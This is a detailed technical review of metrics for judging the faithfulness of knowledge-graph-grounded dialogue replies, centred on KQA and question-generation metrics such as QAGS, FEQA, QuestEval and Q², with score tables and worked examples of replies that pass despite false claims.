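Kang and colleagues compared KQA with human ratings once and found a correlation of 0.42 between its F1 score and how informative people found the replies. That is modest agreement from a small sample, and an informative reply isn't necessarily faithful. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from the scores of systems with more or less access to the right facts.

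### Scores on OpenDialKG

The systems in this table all use T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, but receive different facts from the graph. Space Efficient is the compact encoding that Galetzka and colleagues proposed in 2021.

| System | Facts it receives | KQA exact match | KQA F1 | String matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Knowledge | None | 12.25 | 20.69 | 13.03 |
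| Random Retrieval | Random facts from the subgraph | 31.72 | 38.95 | 32.71 |
| Space Efficient (parallel) | The whole subgraph, compressed | 38.54 | 44.34 | 40.56 |
| All Knowledge | The whole subgraph | 43.58 | 50.60 | 44.25 |
| SURGE | Three retrieved facts | 51.00 | 57.63 | 55.79 |
| Gold Knowledge | The annotated facts, where they exist | 63.32 | 67.90 | Not reported |
| Reference replies | Written by people | 93.30 | 95.21 | 85.75 |

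The bottom row gives an estimate of how often KQA rejects a right answer. Every question comes from a fact in the reference reply, so a perfect question-answering model would score 100 on these replies. KQA's exact-match score is 93.30, so it misses about one right answer in 15. It may miss more in generated replies, because Kang and colleagues made the training pairs from the whole of OpenDialKG, and the question-answering model may have trained on some of these reference replies.

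The top row limits the opposite error, which is accepting a wrong answer. Let p be the share of a system's replies that really give an accepted answer, h the rate at which KQA accepts those replies, and f the rate at which it accepts the others. The score is then

S = h × p + f × (1 − p)

A system's KQA score can't be lower than the share of its wrong replies that KQA accepts (f), as long as KQA accepts a larger share of its right replies (h). The model without the graph scores 12.25, so KQA accepts at most about 12% of its wrong replies. With h at 93.3%, SURGE's score of 51.00 would mean that 54.7% of its replies are right if f is zero, and 49.2% if f is 10%. Either correction is small compared with most gaps in the table. But f may be higher for systems that receive graph facts, because their wrong replies are more likely to mention a right name.

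The model with gold knowledge scores 30 points below the human replies, although Kang and colleagues expected it to be an upper bound for the task. Missing annotations probably explain part of the gap, since the model gets no facts for a turn without gold knowledge.

More surprisingly, random facts raise exact match from 12.25 to 31.72. Where gold knowledge exists, random retrieval ranks the gold fact in its top three only 7.89% of the time, compared with 24.79% for SURGE. A system can evidently score well without the fact the human used, because KQA accepts any of the answer candidates. KQA is therefore a weak test of whether a system chose the most relevant fact.

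All these scores come from single runs. The paper reports scores of 51.00 and 57.63 for a version of SURGE in one place and 51.32 and 58.45 for the same version in another, so differences of less than a point mean little.

On KOMODIS, the film dataset, no system reaches 20 on exact match or F1. Random facts score 12.41 on exact match and 14.17 on F1, the better version of Space Efficient scores 16.46 and 18.70, and the best version of SURGE scores 17.30 and 19.50. SURGE's lead of 0.80 on F1 is about the same as the difference between its two OpenDialKG results. Kang and colleagues give no KOMODIS scores for the human replies or for a model without the graph, so it is unclear how much the systems and the metric each contribute to the low scores. The many KOMODIS replies that need no knowledge can't fully explain them, because KQA skips those turns. The facts that people do state may often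 be asides that a system has no particular reason to mention.

### The human study

Kang and colleagues sampled 30 responses on OpenDialKG and asked 46 annotators to rate them on a three-point scale. The paper doesn't specify which versions of SURGE and Space Efficient the annotators saw. The last two columns below use the versions in the first table.

| System | Consistency | Informativeness | Fluency | KQA F1 | BLEU on single words |
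| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space Efficient | 2.47 | 1.75 | 2.46 | 44.34 | 16.33 |
| All Knowledge | 2.52 | 1.99 | 2.62 | 50.60 | 15.95 |
| SURGE | 2.71 | 2.39 | 2.92 | 57.63 | 17.70 |

KQA ranks the three systems in the same order as the annotators did, while BLEU reverses the lower two. KQA's match is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ranking of three systems would match one time in six.

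The correlation of 0.42 is between informativeness and KQA F1. Kang and colleagues don't give its uncertainty, or say whether they sampled 30 replies in total or 30 from each system. A rough 95% interval follows from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 0.448, with standard error 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

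For 30 points, z is 0.448 ± 0.377, which converts back to a correlation between 0.07 and 0.68. For 90 points, z is 0.448 ± 0.210, which gives a correlation between 0.23 and 0.58. The second interval is probably too narrow, because three replies to the same dialogue aren't independent. So the true correlation is probably positive, but could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong.

Some of the disagreement may not reflect errors in KQA's scores. Its F1 for a single reply is often 0 or 1, while an average over many annotators can take many values in between. Annotators could also reward a true statement about something KQA's questions didn't cover. But the correlation could arise even if KQA's scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A reply such as "I haven't seen it" gets a low rating for informativeness and 0 from KQA, and enough replies like that would produce a positive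 correlation by themselves.

The ratings can't separate these possibilities. The instructions defined informativeness as containing information that was correct and sufficient, which combines accuracy with quantity. Annotators could search the internet and saw related facts from Freebase, the source of the graph. Consistency meant only that a reply made sense in the conversation. Annotators did not rate whether the graph supported the reply, so the study has no faithfulness labels to compare with KQA scores. Kang and colleagues also give no human correlation for string matching or BLEU, so the 0.42 correlation doesn't show that KQA is better than a simpler score.

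A more direct test is feasible. In *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Knowledge Augmentation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a different metric on OpenDialKG. It splits a reply into single claims and has a language model check each one against Wikipedia. On 100 samples, the model's verdicts matched human labels 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was 0.67. Two human annotators had reached a kappa of 0.61 with each other before a third settled their disagreements. Similar human labels for KQA's questions would give h and f directly.

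### What the trained model adds

String matching, which checks whether a reply contains any accepted name, ranks systems almost exactly as KQA does. Kang and colleagues report both scores for seven systems, including two that the first table leaves out. The rankings differ only by a tie for last place on KQA's exact match, and the scores have a correlation of 0.998, so string matching would have been enough to compare these systems. Entity F1 and Knowledge F1 also give the same order.

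The two measures differ most on the human replies, where string matching gives only 85.75. It should give 100, because Kang and colleagues made the questions from names they found in those replies. Presumably their search for names was more lenient when they built the questions than when they scored the replies.

Kang and colleagues argue that string matching is too strict because it rejects partial names, such as an author's first name. That can't explain KQA's higher exact match score, because exact match also rejects partial names. In at least 7.55% of cases, the model marked a span that equals an accepted name although string matching found none in the reply. String matching may have been sensitive to capital letters and punctuation, which exact match usually ignores. Fixing that would take a line of code, not a trained model. The model could also have marked a name in the dialogue history,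 where string matching doesn't look, but that would be an error in KQA.

On generated replies, KQA instead gives a lower score than string matching. SURGE gets 55.79 from string matching and 51.00 from KQA, so at least 4.79% of its replies contain an accepted name that KQA's model didn't mark exactly. Some of these replies may make false statements that happen to mention an accepted name. But if KQA misses 6.7% of right answers here too, those misses would account for about 3.7 points of the difference. Reading a few dozen of these replies would show which explanation is correct, but Kang and colleagues don't report doing so.

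### Right answers without the graph

KQA credits a correct fact regardless of where the system got it. Kang and colleagues also tested BART-base, which is larger than T5-small. With no graph input, it scored 31.17 on exact match and 37.54 on F1, about the same as T5-small with random facts. They attribute this to knowledge the larger model gained in pretraining.

| Graph input | T5-small, exact match | BART-base, exact match |
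| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.25 | 31.17 |
| The whole subgraph (Space Efficient, parallel) | 38.54 | 49.80 |
| Ten facts retrieved by SURGE | 54.50 | 50.84 |

BART-base deserves this credit if faithfulness means agreement with the graph. But KQA can mislead researchers who use it as evidence that a system makes good use of the graph. The two SURGE scores are less than four points apart, but the graph adds 42 points for T5-small and only 20 for BART-base. SURGE's lead over Space Efficient also falls from 16 points to one. A KQA score is hard to interpret unless researchers also score the same language model without the graph. This matters more for current models, which remember far more facts than BART-base.

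Changing the facts can test whether a system relies on them. Kang and colleagues randomly replaced the tails of gold triplets, so that a remembered fact would no longer match, and gave the altered triplets to three versions of SURGE. The version with an extra training objective, which ties each reply to its retrieved facts, scored 27.58 on Knowledge F1, against 26.38 for the same system without it. KQA on unaltered facts shows no such benefit, as exact match was 50.45 with the objective and 51.00 without it. KQA could also be run on altered facts, accepting only the replacement as the answer, and its model has already trained on swapped names.

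Sheikhi and colleagues replaced the names in the dialogue and the triplets with labels such as "Person1", which a language model can't connect to anything it remembers. They then scored the replies with LLM-KAT, their variant of KQA. F1 rose from 83.87 to 88.91 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but only from 76.04 to 76.37 for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that hiding the names makes models rely more on the supplied facts, but some of the gain may come from easier matching, because a label like "Person1" has fewer variants than a real name.

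### Later use of the metric

DialogGSR's exact match of 54.61 and F1 of 60.57 are the highest KQA scores in the table that Park and colleagues published in 2024. The table repeats the SURGE paper's KQA scores for earlier systems but leaves out the version of SURGE that retrieves ten facts, which scored 54.50 and 61.65. DialogGSR scores 0.11 higher than that version on exact match and 1.08 lower on F1. The paper's text also puts DialogGSR's lead on exact match at 4.61 points, but the lead in the table is 3.61 over the best version of SURGE listed.

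KQA alone is therefore poor evidence that DialogGSR gets more facts right than SURGE at its best. The human ratings favor DialogGSR more clearly. Park and colleagues had 22 participants rate replies to 30 OpenDialKG dialogues on the same three criteria, again with access to outside sources:

| Criterion | DialogGSR | SURGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Informativeness | 2.28 | 1.81 |
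| Fluency | 2.64 | 2.53 |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The differences in informativeness and KQA are again in the same direction, but Park and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two for individual replies. Pooling the two human studies wouldn't help, because SURGE's informativeness fell from 2.39 in the first to 1.81 in the second, a drop larger than DialogGSR's lead. Park and colleagues report word-overlap scores but no KQA for KOMODIS and for a version of DialogGSR built on the larger model Llama-3-8B.

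In 2025, Sheikhi and colleagues tested KQA itself, using the artificial passages in which its model always marked an answer. Other question-based metrics can avoid this failure. *Q²* (2021) introduces a metric that generates questions from the reply and answers them with a model that can mark a passage as having no answer.

Sheikhi and colleagues also rescored DialogGSR with LLM-KAT and got an F1 of 55.59, five points below its KQA score. The new score covers only 759 turns with annotated triplets and compares each answer with the entity in that triplet instead of every candidate in the graph, so the gap doesn't mean that KQA inflated the score by five points.

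LLM-KAT also leaves a reply out of the average if it finds no answer in it, which raises the score. Suppose 40 of 100 replies give the right name, 20 give a wrong one and 40 give none. A recall check should score this system at about 40%, but LLM-KAT would score it at 67% because it counts only the 60 replies with an answer. A system could raise its LLM-KAT score by giving vague replies whenever it was unsure, but those replies would lower its KQA score. Sheikhi and colleagues did not compare either metric's verdicts with human labels.

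## How do metrics that write questions from the reply work?

KQA can pass the reply that puts Adam Brown in both *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* and *King Kong*, because it checks only recall. Metrics that check precision work in the opposite direction:

1. Pick out spans in the generated reply, such as "King Kong".
2. Generate a question that each span answers, such as "Which film was Adam Brown in besides The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey?"
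3. Answer the question from the source, which here would be the graph's facts about Adam Brown.
4. Compare that answer with the span.

The graph lists two more *Hobbit* films but not *King Kong*, so the answers differ and the reply loses points. The method can write a separate question for every name in the reply. It also needs no reference reply, so it can score turns that KQA must skip, such as one where the human writer only gave an opinion.

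### From QAGS to QAFactEval

Researchers first built these metrics for news summaries, with the article as the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS. It takes ten names and noun phrases from a summary, generates 100 candidate questions and keeps the 20 most probable. A question-answering model then answers each one twice, from the article X and from the summary Y:

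QAGS(X, Y) = (1/K) Σₖ F1(answer to qₖ from X, answer to qₖ from Y)

where K is the number of questions. In one example, a summary of a knife attack in London called the attacker Faisal Khan, while the article called him Usman Khan. The question "What is the attacker's name?" exposed the difference, although the shared surname still earns an F1 of 0.5.

QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13. With only five questions per summary, the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries fell to 0.42. A chatbot's reply may contain only two or three spans to ask about, so scores for single replies are likely to be noisy.

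In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) simplified the procedure by treating the span itself as the right answer, so the model answers each question only once, from the source. Their generator turns a statement with a masked span into a question, so "Sally was born in 1958", with "1958" masked, becomes "When was Sally born?" When they checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand, about 94% of the questions were sound, and the question-answering model behaved correctly on 78%. In 16% of cases, token F1 penalized right answers that were worded differently, such as "the President of the United States Donald Trump" for "Donald Trump".

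Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions written from the source. The precision half of QuestEval works much like the earlier metrics. The recall half asks whether the summary S answers questions about the source document D:

recall = Σ W(q, D) × (1 − P(no answer | S, q)) ÷ Σ W(q, D)

Both sums run over the questions, and W(q, D) is a trained model's estimate of the probability that question q is important. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in F1. Recall here resembles KQA, but it gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. If KQA did the same, a reply naming *King Kong* would pass.

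Combining the precision and recall halves helps to measure overall quality, but not faithfulness. On one set of summaries, the correlation with ratings of factual consistency was 0.465 for the precision half alone, 0.305 for the recall half and 0.420 for the full metric. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) left out questions from the source, arguing that they may confuse consistency with relevance.

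QAFactEval came from testing each component of such a metric separately. Fabbri and colleagues used SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets in which people had labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones. The best combination reached 77.5 on the validation data, and they then changed one part at a time:

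| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.5 |
| Ask only about named entities, not all short noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Use a smaller question generator trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Compare answers by exact match instead of a trained model | 68.4 |
| Use the weakest of the other question-answering models | 75.7 |
| Use the model's best guess when it finds no answer | 72.1 |

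The choice of question-answering model mattered least. The drop for named entities may be smaller in dialogue, because the summaries contained only three of them on average and wrong names are the typical hallucination in graph-based replies. On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 and QuestEval scored 68.2.

The last row matters when comparing these metrics with KQA, whose model always marks an answer. A false statement can put the right name in the wrong context. If the model has to answer, it may pick that name from the source, so the answers match and the statement counts as correct. QAFactEval avoids this by scoring a question 0 if the source doesn't answer it.

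### How Q² scores a reply

Replies in a conversation mix facts with opinions, greetings and questions to the user, none of which need support from a source. The metric in *Q²* adapts the design to this mixture. Its inputs are a reply and the knowledge text behind it, and it works as follows:

1. spaCy marks all named entities and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A T5-base model trained on SQuAD generates five candidate questions for each span.
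3. A question-answering model answers each candidate from the reply itself. If the answer isn't identical to the span, the metric discards the question. This round-trip filter removes questions that are garbled or ask about something else.
4. The metric also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and questions containing "my" or "your". It keeps the highest-ranked survivor for each span.
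5. The question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the knowledge text. Its training data included unanswerable questions, so it can return no answer.
6. The metric scores each pair of answers and averages the scores over the questions. A system's score is the average over its replies.

Step 6 is where Q² departs furthest from QAGS and FEQA. Let a be the span in the reply and b the answer from the knowledge text. If a and b match word for word, the score is 1. Otherwise, an entailment model judges whether one text follows from another. Its premise is the question followed by b, and its hypothesis is the question followed by a:

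- entailment: 1
- contradiction: 0
- neutral: token F1 between a and b
- no answer in the knowledge text: 0, without using the entailment model

The example in the third row comes from the London attack summary, and the others come from *Q²*. The scores in the first and third rows assume that the entailment model outputs the most natural label.

| Question | Reply | Source | Token F1 | Q² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
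| Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? | LA | Los Angeles | 0 | 1 |
| What are they reliant on? | vulnerable species | conservation | 0 | 0 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday afternoon | Friday | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| What is very acidic? | coffee | No answer | 0 | 0 |

The order of premise and hypothesis matters in the third row. "Friday" in the source doesn't entail "Friday afternoon" in the reply, so the verdict is neutral. But a reply can be vaguer than its source without losing points. If the source had "Friday afternoon" and the reply only "Friday", the source would entail the reply and the score would be 1.

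If no question survives the filters, the entailment model compares the whole knowledge text with the whole reply and gives 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The paper describes this comparison in different directions at different points, but only the one with the knowledge text as premise tests whether the source supports the reply. The metric used this fallback for 6% to 8% of replies that the researchers had picked for their factual content and about 20% of randomly chosen replies, so about a fifth of the scores in an ordinary conversation may not come from question answering. Small talk is one cause, and pronouns are another, as in "he won an album of his own in 2015", because the metric doesn't resolve whom "he" refers to.

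### The coffee example

In the knowledge sentence given to one system in the *Q²* study, coffee is slightly acidic and has a stimulating effect because of its caffeine. The system replied, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans."

The error is the word "very", which can't be a span because it isn't a noun phrase. Q² detects the error through the span "coffee", for which it generates the question "What is very acidic?" The question passes the round-trip filter because the answer from the reply is "coffee". In the knowledge text, coffee is only slightly acidic, so the question-answering model returns no answer and the score is 0.

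This depends entirely on whether the model can abstain. A model like KQA's, which has to mark something, would most likely have marked "Coffee". That would match the span exactly and score 1, even though the reply is wrong.

Averaging can still hide the error. Suppose questions about "stimulating effects" and "humans" are also kept, and both score 1. The reply then gets (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67, which is above the 0.5 cutoff the researchers used to call a reply consistent. Taking the lowest score would flag this reply, but it could also flag a correct reply because of one badly worded question.

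### The test on annotated replies

To test the metric, the researchers labelled replies that two dialogue systems, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, generated on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. For each system, three of the researchers read replies until they had 150 that were inconsistent with the knowledge text and 150 that were consistent. They then labelled both systems' replies to the same dialogues, which gave 1,088 replies in 544 contexts. In these contexts, 34% of dodecaDialogue's replies and 50% of MemNet's were inconsistent. All three annotators also labelled the same 100 replies, with a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.853. Agreement was this high partly because they had left out incoherent replies and pure small talk.

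| Metric | Accuracy | Inconsistent replies caught | Consistent replies accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q² | 77.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| Q² with token F1 only | 73.1% | 91.0% | 55.2% |
| Entailment model alone | 65.3% | 83.7% | 46.8% |

The accuracy in each row is the average of the other two figures, so the test must have had equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent replies, and guessing would score 50%. The entailment-based comparison helps Q² accept more consistent replies, as expected if its purpose is to recognize different wordings of the same answer, but Q² then catches slightly fewer inconsistent ones.

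Even so, Q² rejects about a third of the consistent replies. This would be a bigger problem for a dialogue system that makes fewer errors. If 20% of replies were inconsistent, close to the rate that Dziri and colleagues found for GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, only about 40% of the replies that Q² flagged would be inconsistent. The cutoff of 0.5 was arbitrary, so a better one might improve this.

Much of the signal comes from unanswerable questions. For dodecaDialogue, the source had no answer to 55% of the questions from inconsistent replies and 15% of those from consistent ones. For MemNet, the figures were 62% and 10%. As a check, the researchers replaced each source with the knowledge text from an unrelated dialogue, and 99.6% of the questions then had no answer.

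On 260 replies from another dataset, Topical-Chat, Q² had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human ratings of how well a reply used its knowledge. The best earlier metric reached 0.45, and a word-overlap score reached 0.39.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 is flattering

The main result in *Q²* is a correlation of 0.98 between the metric's ranking of five simulated systems and the human ranking. The researchers started with 244 dialogue contexts for which they had one consistent and one inconsistent reply. For each system, they drew 350 contexts at random from this set, allowing repeats. They set the shares of inconsistent replies in the five systems at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

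If g is the metric's average score for consistent replies, b its average for inconsistent ones and c the share that are inconsistent, a system's expected score is

S = (1 − c) × g + c × b

All five systems draw on the same pool of replies, so apart from sampling noise in g and b, only c differs between them. Any metric with g above b will therefore tend to rank the systems correctly, even if it is often wrong about individual replies. Simple word overlap between the reply and the knowledge text reached 0.88 on this test.

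Real systems differ in style and length as well as accuracy, which changes g and b. Q² gave dodecaDialogue's consistent replies an average of 0.696 and its inconsistent ones 0.238, while MemNet's averages were 0.756 and 0.135. With these averages, if dodecaDialogue made errors in 5% of its replies and MemNet in 10%, they would score 0.673 and 0.694, so Q² would rank MemNet higher despite its doubled error rate. The simulation can't reveal this problem because it mixes the two systems' replies. On random samples of their actual replies, Q² scored dodecaDialogue higher, by 0.496 to 0.448, but their error rates were much further apart than in this example.

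### When the source is a graph

A question-answering model trained on Wikipedia passages can't search a graph, so the simplest solution is to turn the triplets into text. Dziri and colleagues did this when they applied FEQA to OpenDialKG, joining the dialogue history and all triplets in the one-hop subgraph into one document and treating the reply as its summary. The triplets can also be rewritten as sentences. *Graph vs. Sequence* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of (Ryan Reynolds, starred actors, *Turbo*) written as "Ryan Reynolds starred in Turbo". Sentences are closer to the model's training text, but someone has to supply a wording for each relation.

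A question is also more likely to have several right answers when the source is a list of facts. Suppose a reply correctly says Adam Brown was in *The Hobbit: The Desolation of Smaug*, and the question is "Which film was Adam Brown in?" The source lists three films, and the model may pick *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*. Token F1 is then 0.29, and an entailment model could classify the two answers as contradictory. KQA avoids this by accepting every answer candidate. A metric that writes questions from the reply could do the same if it kept the graph's structure instead of flattening it into text.

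In *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) trained T5 models to write questions about structured data and to answer questions directly from it. They had no ready-made questions about such data, so they started with datasets that pair a table or a set of triplets with a written description. They used a generator trained on SQuAD to write questions and answers from each description, then replaced the description with the data to create training examples. The models still read the data as a string of text, but they have learned its format.

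In one example, two triplets record that James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. For a correct description, the metric generated the question "Who discovered 101 helena?", found Watson in the triplets and gave a score of 1. A garbled description said that a "james patson" died in California. The question "Where did james patson die?" had no answer in the data, so the score was 0. The metric compares answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar words are in context, because the data may contain "Place of birth: France" where the text has "She is a French...", and F1 would find no overlap.

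Rebuffel and colleagues tested the metric on WebNLG, a dataset of triplets with descriptions, using human ratings of 2,000 texts from ten systems. The metric's scores had a correlation of 0.735 with ratings of whether a text correctly represented its data. The ordinary text version of QuestEval, which compared each text with a human-written reference, reached 0.710, and the best word-overlap score reached 0.640. With models trained on a different dataset, the metric still reached 0.715. On Wikipedia infoboxes, which are much larger, the correlation was only 0.182.

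WebNLG is an easier case than dialogue because a description should cover all its triplets, whereas a reply needs only one or two facts from a large subgraph. Data-QuestEval keeps the recall component of QuestEval, so it would penalize a reply about Adam Brown's films for omitting his birthplace. The precision component alone would make more sense for measuring faithfulness in dialogue.

### Results on OpenDialKG

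Dziri and colleagues found that human replies scored only 33.34 out of 100 on FEQA. GPT-2 scored 26.54, and the weakest of their three baseline systems scored 19.54, so only 13.8 points separate that system from a person. Some human replies mention entities that the source doesn't support. But a classifier that Dziri and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations flagged only 5.2% of the human replies, so opinions, pronouns and awkwardly written triplets probably account for much of the low score. Unlike Q², FEQA doesn't filter out personal questions.

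*RHO (ρ)* reports both FEQA and QuestEval, again with the triplets and dialogue history as the source. It compares its system with NPH, a method by Dziri and colleagues that replaces suspect names in a reply with entities from the graph. Three annotators also judged whether each of 100 replies per system was faithful. The re-ranking step in the table chooses among several candidate replies by how well each fits the graph.

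| System | FEQA | QuestEval, without reference | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with NPH | 40.83 | 42.45 | 72.67% |
| BART with NPH | 42.41 | 43.56 | 75.00% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 45.96 | 46.03 | 80.67% |
| RHO | 47.99 | 46.41 | 81.67% |

Both metrics rank the four systems in the same order as the annotators. This is better evidence than the human study of KQA provides, because the annotators judged faithfulness itself and could see the triplets. But the two versions of RHO differ by only one percentage point, or three judgments out of 300, so the table supports only the conclusion that both metrics correctly place RHO above the NPH systems.

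FEQA and QuestEval don't always rank systems the same way. EARL, an older system, scored slightly higher than plain BART on FEQA (39.93 against 39.00) but seven points lower on QuestEval. This may be because the recall half of QuestEval gives higher scores to replies that cover more of the source. The annotators didn't rate EARL, so it is unclear which ranking was right.

Scores from different papers are not comparable either. *RHO (ρ)* reports a FEQA score of 39.60 for plain GPT-2, while Dziri and colleagues reported 26.54 for the same baseline. That 13-point gap is almost twice RHO's lead over GPT-2 with NPH. Combining the two papers' figures would place plain GPT-2 above the human replies. To prevent such confusion, Rebuffel and colleagues' code produces a short string that identifies the models and preprocessing used to compute each score.

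Yang and colleagues used Q² to compare systems that receive their knowledge as text with systems that receive it as a graph. They tested three architectures. This table gives Q² scores with entailment-based comparison on OpenDialKG and on FaithDial, a version of *Wizard of Wikipedia* in which people rewrote the hallucinated replies. The FaithDial figures are for topics that also appear in the training data.

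| Architecture | OpenDialKG, text | OpenDialKG, graph | FaithDial, text | FaithDial, graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder only | 41.56 | 43.56 | 54.31 | 36.42 |
| Encoder and decoder | 41.91 | 38.82 | 61.44 | 39.51 |
| Two encoders and decoder | 45.89 | 42.05 | 66.67 | 46.04 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that text is better for factual consistency, but their evidence comes mostly from FaithDial and *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Those datasets have no graph, so the researchers extracted triplets from the text with an automatic tool, which loses information. They also calculated Q² from the text, and they warn that this may favor systems that received text. A system could state its triplets accurately and still lose points because the extraction had distorted them.

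OpenDialKG gives the fairer comparison because each sentence and its triplet contain the same fact. The differences there are only two to four points, and the graph-based system scores higher for one of the three architectures. People comparing replies on OpenDialKG preferred the text-based system 69% of the time for the architecture with two encoders, and were almost evenly split for the others.

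In Yang and colleagues' results, Q² scores are lower with entailment-based comparison than with token F1 in every row, on all three datasets, whereas in the original Q² experiments they were higher on every set of replies. Either the setup differed or the two columns were swapped, which is another reason not to compare Q² scores across papers.

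## Which false statements can a reply contain and still pass KQA?

A reply passes KQA if the question-answering model marks one name that the graph accepts for one question. Every other statement in the reply can be false. These two invented replies answer the question "The Looking Glass Wars written by":

| Reply | Correct claims | KQA exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Frank Beddor wrote The Looking Glass Wars. It came out in 1951, won the Pulitzer Prize and became a Tim Burton film." | 1 of 4 | 1 |
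| "Terry Pratchett wrote The Looking Glass Wars. It's a fantasy novel from 2004 that retells Alice's Adventures in Wonderland." | 3 of 4 | 0 |

KQA correctly fails the second reply, because the user wanted to know the author. But the first reply gets a perfect score even though three quarters of its claims are false, and it would get the same score if it ended after its first sentence.

A system can score well on KQA even if many of its replies contain a false claim. Suppose each reply makes n claims, each claim is correct with probability p, and errors are independent. With a perfect question-answering model, the average KQA score is p, but the share of replies without a false claim is pⁿ. If p is 0.9 and n is 4, the KQA score is 90%, while 34% of the replies contain at least one false claim. Real errors aren't independent, and the gap could be wider in practice because a system that retrieves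 facts often has support for the fact being checked but not for the remarks it adds.

### Errors in replies that the papers print as successes

In an example from the SURGE paper, a user who loved *Moby Dick* wants something similar. SURGE replies, "Moby Dick was written by Herman Melville. He also wrote The Whale." Kang and colleagues call this response factually correct. But *The Whale* is another title for *Moby Dick*, a fact included in the reference reply, so SURGE has recommended the book the user just finished. The mistake probably comes from the graph, where the novel's entry is named "Moby Dick; The Whale". KQA's question would be about the author, and "Herman Melville" would score 1.

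An appendix to the same paper presents six more replies as correct, but three of them give a person the wrong role. One of the replies that Park and colleagues present as successes for their system, DialogGSR, makes the same mistake.

| Person | Claim in the reply | Relation in the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rob Marshall | He "wrote" *Memoirs of a Geisha* and other films | directed by |
| Simon Wood | He "directed" *The One That Got Away* | written by |
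| Tony Tanner | He is an actor who "starred in" *Mansfield Park* | written by |
| Maria Semple (DialogGSR) | She "wrote" the TV program *Mad About You* | TV program produced |

Neither paper gives a KQA score for any of these replies, so the scores have to be inferred from the metric's definition. If the reference reply names a work that the relation links to the person, the question is something like "Rob Marshall directed by" in reverse, and the answer candidates are his films. The model marks the film title in the reply, which matches one of the candidates, so the score is 1. The comparison doesn't include the verb "wrote". The verb could affect the score only by leading the model to mark something else, and these replies contain little else to mark.

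In the Simon Wood conversation, the user mistakenly asked for movies by "director Simon Wood". SURGE had retrieved the facts that he is an author and that he wrote *The One That Got Away*, but its reply accepted the mistake. A reply that corrected the user and named the book would have been much better, and KQA would have given it the same score. The Maria Semple case is less clear. The graph lists her only as a producer of the program, but the reference reply also calls her a screenwriter, so the claim may be true even though the retrieved fact doesn't support it.

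A reply can also pass KQA when it applies a correct answer to too many things. Another user in the examples from Park and colleagues chooses *The Tale of Peter Rabbit* from two Beatrix Potter books and asks when "these books" were written. DialogGSR replies that they came out in 1905. In the graph, 1905 is the date for *The Tale of Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle*, but *Peter Rabbit* appeared in 1902. The reference reply contains the same mistake. DialogGSR's reply would still get full marks on a question about the release year of *Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle*.

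KQA could even pass the three replies that Kang and colleagues print as failures. In one, SURGE repeats a title, writing that an actor from *Deadpool* "also starred in The Last Man and The Last Man". His name would still be a correct answer to a question about the cast of *Deadpool*. In another, SURGE correctly names a film by the screenwriter Tony Gilroy, and Kang and colleagues count it as a failure only because the retrieved facts don't address the user's question. In the third, SURGE writes of *Wicked*, "It is a play written by Jennifer L. Armentrout and released in 2008." Armentrout's *Wicked* is a novel, but the person whose reply SURGE was replacing had called it a play in their previous turn, and SURGE repeated this. Because 2008 matches a release year in the graph, the reply would score 1 on a question about the year. With the right questions, all nine replies in the appendix could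 pass, so KQA would not separate the six successes from the three failures.

### When the right name is there for the wrong reason

The passage includes the dialogue history, so the model can find an accepted answer that the system never gave. In another example from Kang and colleagues, the speakers have already discussed *Of Mice and Men* and *The Red Pony* when the user asks for other books by John Steinbeck. SURGE suggested *Tortilla Flat*, a good answer. But every Steinbeck book in the graph is an answer candidate, presumably including the two already discussed. If the system had replied "Sorry, I can't think of any", the model would still have had to mark something. It would most likely have marked one of the titles in the history, and the reply would then have scored 1.

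Researchers can measure how often the history supplies the accepted answer by scoring it without a reply. Because an empty last turn is unlike anything in the training data, they should also try a fixed reply such as "I'm not sure". Questions that still get an accepted answer can't be used to distinguish a good reply from an empty one, so researchers should drop them or report their share next to the KQA score. The share is probably not huge. The T5-small model without graph facts scores 12.25 on exact match, so the history could have supplied the accepted answer for at most about one in eight of its questions.

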